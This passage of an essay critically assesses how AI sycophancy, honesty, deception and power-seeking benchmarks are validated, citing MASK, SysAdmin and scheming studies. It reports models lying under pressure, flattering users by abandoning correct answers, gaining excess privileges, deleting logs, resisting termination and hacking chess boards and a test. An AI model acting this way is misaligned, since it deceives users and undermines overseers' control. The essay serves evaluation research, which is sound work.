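Llama and Qwen gave up a correct answer in almost the same share of all trials. But Llama had fewer correct answers to give up, so it gave up a much larger share of them. Counting every change would exaggerate the difference between the two models, and dividing the lost correct answers by all trials would hide it, so the last row is the right measure for this claim.

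That measure still follows ability across the three models, since the most accurate model gave up the smallest share of its correct answers. But the relation can reverse within a model, so competence can't be the whole explanation. Qwen gave up 64% of its correct answers in English, where it was most accurate (70%), and 10% in Japanese, where it was least accurate (60%).

The models' ranking also depended on the type of pressure. When the user flatly said that the answer was wrong, Llama gave up correct answers most often and Qwen least. When the user said that most people disagreed, Qwen gave them up most often and GPT-5.4 mini least. Three models are too few to support a correlation, but the result suggests that even tests of a single claim may rank models differently.

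### Stubbornness

A model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score on any test that counts only lost correct answers. It would also be a bad assistant, because users are sometimes right. The control is the one from the earlier tables, how often the model drops a wrong answer when the user gives a sound argument. Sinha, in *SycoBench-600*, calls the ability to accept correct suggestions and resist incorrect ones "correction selectivity". With invented figures:

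| | Drops a correct answer | Accepts a sound correction | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Model B | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| Model C | 60% | 85% | 25 points |

A looks best on the first column alone. The second column shows that A is merely stubborn, while C gives in to nearly everyone. A tester should publish both rates and the difference between them, because a model with rates of 5% and 30% would have the same difference as C but a very different fault.

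SycEval's progressive changes provide part of this control, but its weaker objections give the model no reason to change. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B moved to the right answer more than 95% of the time when an objection after its reply named that answer. This result alone could reflect either openness or mere compliance, and the same model often followed wrong suggestions in the audit too.

Celebi and colleagues tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions in which a confident expert always asserted a wrong option. GPT-5 followed the expert 4% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-1.5B did so 94% of the time. Their scheme has a category for stubborn errors, but because the expert was never right, we can't tell from GPT-5's 4% whether the model weighs what users say or ignores them.

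Tests of the other two claims have the same weakness. On the Perez items, a model that always contradicts the user scores 0% and looks better than a neutral model, which scores 50%. On ELEPHANT's two-sided quarrels, a model that tells both sides they are wrong never counts as sycophantic.

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own test of echoed opinions. They wrote prompts in which users seemed to believe or doubt 349 factual claims, and had judge models estimate how strongly each reply supported the claim. A score of 20 means that a model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. Claude Fable 5 scored 1 in conversation and GLM-5.2 scored 28. The prompts contain no new evidence, so a model should ignore the user's stance, but a model that also ignored good evidence would do just as well.

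The Pander Score provides some convergent evidence. Botas and colleagues calculated a second score from prompts that assign a task instead of asking a question, such as writing a report that takes a doubtful claim for granted. Across six leading models, the two scores correlate at about 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.99. But both scores use the same claims and judges, so the correlation is closer to evidence of reliability than to evidence that different methods agree.

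### Asking people what they see

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy and found no study that measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, have since built a questionnaire for this. They drew on dictionaries and earlier research to write 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour. In three studies, 877 people each read a conversation and rated the chatbot on the statements, and the researchers kept the eight that worked best. These form three facets:

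- *Uncritical agreement*, such as supporting the user's viewpoint.
- *Obsequiousness*, such as excessive flattery.
- *Excitement*, such as enthusiasm about the conversation.

In the second and third studies, the researchers used chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user. The two groups' scores differed clearly in this known-groups test. On a scale from 1 to 5, the flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70 in the second study, and 3.94 and 2.92 in the third. But these groups were easy to tell apart, because a chatbot instructed to challenge people is further from flattery than an ordinary one.

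Rehani and colleagues conclude that the facets share one underlying construct, but their design may exaggerate the evidence for this. Agreement and obsequiousness correlated at 0.61 and 0.49 in the two studies, but the chatbots' instructions had raised or lowered both together. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the correlation among chatbots with the same instructions was only about 0.2 to 0.3.

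The researchers also had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations, and concluded that automated raters can do what human raters do. The models did rate the two kinds of chatbot differently, but they exaggerated the difference in excitement. People in the second study rated flattering and challenging chatbots 0.42 points apart on that facet, while GPT-4 rated them 2.16 points apart. GPT-4 may have given flattering chatbots higher ratings on every facet simply because they were flattering. A tester who used such a judge to check whether the facets are distinct would probably conclude that they aren't.

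Testers can use the scale without knowing the correct answers, so it works for advice about relationships or grief. For the same reason, a chatbot that agrees with a user who happens to be right will score high on uncritical agreement. The scale measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems, so testers need other evidence to show that the chatbot's approval was undeserved.

### Warmth and agreeableness

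Rehani and colleagues found that chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also seemed more empathetic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24 in the two studies. Warmth may therefore cause sycophancy, or people and judges may mistake it for sycophancy.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) gave 275 personas to each of 13 small models and measured how often each persona agreed with users' opinions. More agreeable personas agreed more often in nine of the models, with correlations of up to 0.87. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest of the 13, the correlation was −0.48. Like all correlations across personas, these are weak evidence about sycophancy as a trait of models. Each model also rated the agreeableness of its own personas, and one part of the agreeableness questionnaire measures a preference for avoiding conflict, which is nearly the same as agreeing with people. Most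 personas also made the models less sycophantic than they were without one. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the correlation of 0.87, agreed 36% of the time without a persona and 5% on average with one.

An experiment is better evidence. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to be warm and reported the results in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Rehani and colleagues' summary, the training substantially increased sycophancy, and more so when users expressed vulnerability. It could also reduce accuracy. A judge that mistook a kind tone for flattery could explain higher sycophancy scores but not less accurate answers, so warmth training probably changes what models say as well as how they say it. But a less accurate model may give up answers because it is less confident in them, so here too a tester should count only questions that both the warm and original models first answered correctly.

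If warmth causes sycophancy, a tester shouldn't simply adjust scores for warmth, because that would remove part of the sycophancy being measured, as adjusting for capability can. Training one copy of a model to be warm but candid would show whether a model can be warm without being sycophantic.

### Several traits or poor tests

The low correlations have two possible explanations. The tests may measure different traits, or they may be poor measures of one trait.

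There are several reasons to think that the different kinds of sycophancy are separate traits. Their definitions allow a model to have one without the others, and dropping a correct answer depends on what the model knows in a way that approving of somebody's conduct does not. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, harmful training made models agree much more with users' political views but hardly changed how often they abandoned an answer when asked "Are you sure?"

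However, the tests' faults are large enough to produce low correlations by themselves. Moving one instruction changed the gap between two models by 26.8 points. By the earlier formula for measurement error, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.3 if both tests had reliabilities of 0.5. The low correlations in Syco-bench fit either explanation, because its parts differ in both behaviour and format.

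To find out whether the three behaviours reflect one trait or several, researchers would have to measure each behaviour with at least two methods, using the same few dozen models, and build a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Until then, it seems better to assume that the traits are different, or at least that dropping correct answers is separate from the other two. Testers should publish a separate score for each behaviour, since they can still average the scores later if sycophancy turns out to be one trait.

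The table shows what the evidence supports for each claim separately. Where the evidence comes from a newer test of the same behaviour, the cell includes that test's name.

| Evidence | Giving up a correct answer | Echoing opinions | Protecting self-image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People agree with the judge model | Supporting: agreement of 0.70 (1 is perfect) on 48 replies | Supporting: correlation of 0.77 (Pander Score) | Supporting: 86% agreement on advice replies |
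| Tests of the same behaviour rank models alike | Opposing: the order changes with the type of pressure (three models) | Supporting: 0.90 between two versions of the Pander Score (six models) | Opposing: below 0.3 between parts of Syco-bench |
| Incidental wording doesn't reorder models | Opposing: moving one instruction had opposite effects on two models | Supporting: changing who wrote the conversational prompts reversed no clear difference (Pander Score) | Missing: wording changes scores, but its effect on the order is unknown |
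| The score is separate from capability | Opposing: the most accurate of three models gave way least | Opposing: the sycophancy benchmark in *Safetywashing* correlated with capability at −0.67 | Missing |
| The score is separate from warmth | Missing | Opposing: up to 0.87 with agreeableness, across personas | Supporting: only 0.24 to 0.32 with perceived empathy (Social Sycophancy Scale) |
| The test exposes stubborn or harsh models | Missing from SycEval's weaker objections, which give no reason to change | Missing | Missing |
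| Preference training raises the score | Opposing: in one of three families | Supporting: in two of three families | Opposing: in one of three families |
| Changing the trait changes the score | Missing | Supporting: steering worked in two of three models | Supporting: flattering chatbots scored higher (Social Sycophancy Scale) |
| The score predicts behaviour with real users | Missing | Missing | Missing |

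## Honesty and power-seeking: what the evidence supports

Tests of honesty and power-seeking are hard to validate for different reasons. A false statement is a lie only if the model believed something else, so an honesty test has to measure belief as well as behaviour. Power-seeking is easier to observe, but most models show it so rarely that their scores hardly differ.

### Honesty and accuracy

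TruthfulQA, from 2022, is the best-known case of an accuracy test being mistaken for an honesty test. It has 817 questions that people often answer with a misconception. At first, larger models did worse on it because they repeated the misconceptions more often. Even larger models then did better, which is why its scores have the 0.81 correlation with capability described earlier. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 model card as an example of a developer confusing accuracy with honesty, because in it Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as tests of whether models gave accurate, factual information.

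Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Model A has the right belief 90% of the time but contradicts its belief on 40% of questions. Model B has the right belief only 60% of the time but always says what it believes. A's answers are true 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 for true beliefs it states, plus 0.1 × 0.4 for false beliefs it contradicts) and B's are true 60% of the time, so a truthfulness test would rate them about the same.

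MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) measures belief separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. The tester gives the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie about the proposition. It might ask for a press statement that would read better with a false figure.
2. The tester asks about the proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions there are two further questions on related details. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
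3. A judge model works out which version of the proposition each answer supports, and a program compares them. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie. Comparing the belief with the facts gives a separate score for accuracy.

The 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested often lied. The rate was 63.0% for Grok 2, 44.5% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

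Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty (95% interval roughly −0.80 to −0.28). This is good discriminant evidence that MASK isn't just another test of knowledge. But the scoring may produce part of the negative correlation. A model without a consistent belief about a proposition can't lie about it, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each lie about 40% of the propositions on which they have a belief. If the smaller model has a belief on 50% of the propositions and the larger on 90%, their lie rates across all propositions will be 20% and 36%. Counting only the propositions on which a model has a belief removes this effect.

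The honesty score is 1 minus the lie rate, so evasive answers raise it, as refusals do on other tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, even though no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases.

Ren and colleagues also had models choose between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report, and estimated how much each model valued the honest ones. Models that placed more value on honesty tended to lie less, with a correlation of −0.52. This is some convergent evidence, because choosing between outcomes is a different method from writing under pressure. A tester should still check whether the correlation remains after adjusting for computing power, which was about as strongly related to lying.

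Their other check is weaker. They asked GPT-4o after each answer whether it had been truthful, and its replies matched the MASK labels 83.6% of the time. But a model that always said it had been untruthful would have matched about half of the labels, and the question largely repeats the neutral question used to establish what the model believed.

### What the elicited belief can stand for

The elicited belief is a partial criterion. A tester can check a statement against it without knowing the facts, but it comes from the model being tested. Strictly speaking, it shows only how the model answers when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a different answer.

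If a model gives the same false answer with and without pressure, MASK counts the answer as an honest mistake. MASK therefore can't detect a lie that the model also tells when asked neutrally.

A changed answer isn't always a lie either, because a prompt can change what a model believes. Ren and colleagues therefore left out prompts that claim new evidence, and they also avoided obvious fiction. But they built the intent to mislead into the examples and did not check the model's responses for it. A model that drafts a misleading press statement may be treating the claims as its client's rather than its own. In that case, the draft could do the same harm as a lie, but it would be better evidence of compliance than of a tendency to lie.

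In one of MASK's six kinds of prompt, the tester doesn't elicit a belief. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the instructions give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. The model has certainly received the facts, so comparing its answer with them is sound, but the instructions come close to ordering the lie. Testers should report these cases separately, because a model that obeys such instructions could be honest elsewhere.

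### Two deception scores and their correlation

Wu, Du and colleagues doubt that a model's answer to a neutral question is always honest. Their paper *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (August 2025) presents a test with no pressure in the prompt. The model reads a shuffled list of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and has to say whether one person can reach another through the chain. The answer is yes if the chain is complete and no if a link is missing. When a link is missing, the model then gets a shorter question that depends on the same link.

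Wu and colleagues calculate two scores. Leaving out a correction for models that prefer the word "yes" or "no", they are:

intention = log(share of complete lists answered correctly / share of broken lists answered correctly)

behaviour = share of broken lists answered wrongly but followed by a correct answer to the shorter question

An intention score far from zero means that the model's errors lean towards either inventing links or ignoring them, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a hidden objective. They treat the model's answer to an easier question as its real belief, and a high behaviour score means that the model often contradicts that answer. Across 16 models, the behaviour score and the size of the intention score had a rank correlation above 0.69. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of deception rather than simple error.

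But both scores depend on errors on the same broken lists. The invented models below are never deceptive. They just overlook gaps, to different degrees. All three answer 95% of complete lists correctly, and after a mistake they get the shorter question right half the time:

| Broken lists answered wrongly | Intention score | Behaviour score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
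| 60% | 0.87 | 0.30 |

The two scores rank these models identically. The way the scores are calculated doesn't guarantee that they correlate in every sample, since a model that guesses at random has an intention score of zero but a fairly high behaviour score. Still, carelessness would explain the observed correlation about as well as deception would. Both scores also rose as the list got longer, as errors of any kind would.

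Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is enough on its own. A high intention score may come from hallucination, and a high behaviour score may come from a lack of ability. They therefore rely on the two scores together, but a model that is bad at spotting gaps will score high on both.

One of their experiments also counts against a common cause. They told two models that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed, which moved the intention scores towards inventing links but hardly changed the behaviour scores. If a single tendency to deceive produced both scores, they should have risen together. A fairer test of the correlation would compare models with the same error rate on broken lists, because differences in that rate could not then explain any remaining correlation.

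### Tests that define deception differently

Some deception tests should correlate weakly with each other because they measure different things. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 50 benchmarks by what the model misrepresents, how it does so, and whether the deception serves a goal. All 50 test for fabrication (stating something false), but only nine test for omission, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. Twenty-one concern claims about the world, while few concern claims about a model's sources or its own abilities.

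Shi and colleagues classify TruthfulQA as a test of behavioural deception, in which false output is a side effect of training, and MASK as a test of strategic deception, in which the model selects false output to advance an objective. If the two tests were related only through capability, their correlation would be very roughly 0.81 × −0.60 = −0.49. Anyone who expected two "honesty" tests to agree might discard a good one because of that negative correlation.

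Different definitions of deception can give different results even for a single conversation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, applied several measures of deception to the same dialogues, including one in which a seller describes a house to a buyer. One measure, deceptive regret, is based on how far the buyer's beliefs move, whether toward the truth or away from it. A seller who corrects a buyer's mistake can therefore score as high as one who misleads the buyer. Abdulhai and colleagues instead propose belief misalignment, which is based on how far the buyer's beliefs are from the truth. It agreed with human judgements better than the other measures did.

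The table shows how four of these definitions treat a model that sincerely repeats a false claim about a food supplement:

| Source | What counts as deception | Does a sincere mistake count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues | Output that systematically gives people false beliefs | Yes, if it is systematic |
| Ren and colleagues | A statement that contradicts the model's own belief | No |
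| Wu and colleagues | One-sided errors that the model contradicts on easier questions | Sometimes |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Beliefs in the listener that are far from the truth | Yes, if the listener believes it |

A tester should choose one of these before predicting any correlations. MASK supports the claim that some models contradict themselves under pressure more than others. It doesn't support claims about omission or misleading emphasis, and a model trained to avoid outright lies might use more of both.

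### Power-seeking from games to servers

MACHIAVELLI (2023) scored models on power-seeking and other unethical choices in text-based games. A player who gathers power in a game may just be playing well, so it is hard to tell what a high score implies about an AI agent at work. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) keeps MACHIAVELLI's definition of power-seeking, which is acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. It applies that definition to models that administer a Linux computer in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage.

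In each run, a model works through ten maintenance tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. A judge model looks for five indicators:

- *Self-preservation*, such as adding its own access key so that it can get back in.
- *Increased autonomy*, such as giving itself administrator rights that the task doesn't need.
- *Resource acquisition*, such as collecting unnecessary data.
- *Environment modification*, such as changing security settings without permission.
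- *Strategic concealment*, such as deleting logs.

Azarm and colleagues ran seven models ten times in each of four conditions, which gave 2,800 tasks. The conditions varied whether the model faced termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and whether it knew that someone would review its work for shortcuts. The judge flagged 51 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers rejected 11 of those. The last column below covers a behaviour that Azarm and colleagues scored separately, refusing a security alert that told the model to abandon its task:

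| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Average score for resisting a change of goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.029 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.295 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.028 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0 |

More than half of the corrected cases come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge. Azarm and colleagues attribute part of its rate to hallucination. The model could see the names of later tasks, and after finishing a task it sometimes started the next one without instructions. Among the other six models, chance alone would produce about 60% of the variance in the rate.

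Resisting termination is part of the definition of power-seeking, but refusing the alert doesn't count towards the main score. If it did, Claude Opus 4.6 would look far worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the last column shows. Opus usually said the alert was a social engineering attempt because it arrived as a user message rather than a system message. That could be resistance to oversight or sensible caution about impostors. Sending the same alert through a channel the model has reason to trust would help distinguish the two.

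Azarm and colleagues also ran a known-groups test, in which they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can recognise blatant power-seeking, but this is little evidence that it can recognise subtle cases. Reviewers agreed with the judge on every unflagged task they sampled, and the correction assumes that the judge missed nothing in the rest of the 2,749. Although the judge flagged every instructed run, the published average scores for overall power-seeking differ less clearly, at 0.093 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the instruction and 0.060 without it.

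The termination threat did not have the effect a self-preservation theory would predict. The flagged rate was 1.0% with the threat alone and 2.0% with neither manipulation, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. Opus did react to the threat by returning to failed tasks to raise its pass rate, and it openly said why.

### Why rare behaviour weakens correlations

Suppose that 20 of 24 models score zero on each of two power-seeking tests. If the tester records only whether a model ever sought power, the correlation depends entirely on how many of the four non-zero models are the same on both tests:

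| Models that are non-zero on both tests | Correlation | Probability if the tests are unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.20 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.01% |

A difference of one model changes the correlation by 0.30. Using the actual rates doesn't help much, because one model with a high rate on both tests can produce a strong correlation by itself.

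The zeros are also unreliable. Suppose each model has the same true rate on both tests, and these rates follow an exponential distribution averaging 0.2%, with most models below the average and a few well above it. With 100 tasks per test, about 20 of the 24 models will score zero on each. The expected correlation between the tests is only 0.17, although the true rates correlate perfectly, because most of the variation in the scores is luck. Raising it to 0.8 would take about 2,000 tasks per test.

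A low correlation between two such tests is therefore as uninformative as one between tests that nearly every model passes. Testers can run more tasks, stage more tempting situations, or score degrees of the behaviour, such as whether a model looked for extra access, tried to get it or used it. Graded scores would separate some of the models that now all score zero, but someone would have to show that the lower grades predict the higher ones.

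### Access for the task and access for its own sake

An administrator often needs extra access to do a job, so a model may take administrator rights because the task seemed to require them, whether or not it did. Azarm and colleagues therefore define the minimum access for each task and flag only what exceeds it. But they deliberately chose tasks where extra power is useful but unnecessary, so a model may exceed the minimum just because doing so makes the task faster to finish.

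Task difficulty seems to affect how often models seek power. Models that took 16 to 20 turns on a task showed power-seeking 8.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% when they took five turns or fewer. Longer attempts give a model more chances to do something excessive, but they also occur when the obvious approach has failed and extra access looks more useful.

The control that separates the two explanations offers the same access in a task where it's no help. With invented figures:

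| | Takes access that would help | Takes access that is useless for the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40% | 2% |
| Model B | 40% | 35% |

An ordinary test that includes only the first column would rate the models as equal. The second column shows that A takes access because the task needs it, while B takes it regardless. But B might do more than tasks require in general. To check, the tester can offer something equally useless for the task that gives no power, such as an extra set of fonts. If B installs the fonts as often as it takes the access, it has a general tendency to do too much rather than a tendency to seek power.

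### A loading of −0.113

Petrova and Burden found that self-preservation was the only behaviour without a positive loading (−0.113). They conclude that models with high general alignment show less self-preservation, and that the trait may need targeted training.

Their scoring rubric implies the opposite. In its example, a user asks the model whether developers should remove a kill switch that can terminate it. A model that clearly supports keeping the switch gets 5 and one that argues against human control gets 1, so a high score means less self-preservation. If the published scores follow the rubric, the negative loading means models with higher general alignment were slightly more self-preserving. Petrova and Burden's interpretation would be right only if they had reversed the scores before the analysis.

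In either case, the loading of −0.113 is too small to support a conclusion. With 24 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, without accounting for similarities between models from the same developer. Self-preservation could be moderately related to the general factor in either direction, or unrelated to it.

The loading may also be low because the kill-switch question asks for an opinion, while many of the other scenarios test how a model behaves under pressure. The 25-model comparison of self-reports and behaviour showed that the two often differ.

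The result is still a problem for treating self-preservation as an indicator of power-seeking, as SysAdmin does. Power-seeking had a loading of 0.737 on the first component in the same data, so if the two behaviours shared only that component, they would correlate at about −0.08. SysAdmin's indicators don't clearly converge either. Its published scores for self-preservation and environment modification have a rank correlation of about 0.04 across the seven models, although there are too few models, with rates too low, to support a firm conclusion. Until better data exist, testers should report the indicators separately.

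### Scheming and the ape-language studies

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, repeats the mistakes of attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who raised a chimpanzee called Washoe reported that she had learned 132 signs and had signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and consisted mostly of repeated requests for an orange.

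Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming have similar problems: they rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, use vague theory and describe models in language that assumes intentions. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these might have been bad moves.

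Their most useful proposal is to repeat an experiment with a harmless scenario. Many studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its work no matter what and to shut down, and describe the outcome as resistance to shutdown. A tester could instead tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers just as often, the original result shows how models handle conflicting instructions and is not specific to shutdown. SysAdmin meets several of their demands by reporting rates and varying the threat and the oversight separately, but it has no such control.

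Some people who probe models for failures reply that they don't need controls, because they want to refute the claim that a model always follows its specification, which takes only one violation. This is a good defence of the practice, but it doesn't support a claim about how often models misbehave or why. Summerfield and colleagues make the same point with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out, since one bad call doesn't show whether the player is a cheat or made a mistake.

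Another objection is that scheming could be catastrophic, so researchers should accept weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the stakes shouldn't affect how anyone assesses the evidence. That seems right, but it still allows precautions. A company can restrict a model because of a 5% chance that it schemes without claiming to have shown that it does. Summerfield and colleagues concede more to the objection that models are improving quickly, because running every control could delay a result until it no longer matters.

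Whether scheming on instruction should count depends partly on definition. Summerfield and colleagues consider it much less worrying, since people can tell an obedient model to do something else. Obedience is less reassuring when the person giving instructions has bad intentions, but that is a misuse risk, which calls for a different test.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens the suspicion that models behave this way only in contrived stories, because nobody had written that target into a scenario. It is weaker evidence of power-seeking, because the models used the access to try to cheat on a test. The incident therefore belongs in the first column of the access table. Nobody knows what the same models would have done if the access had been useless to them.
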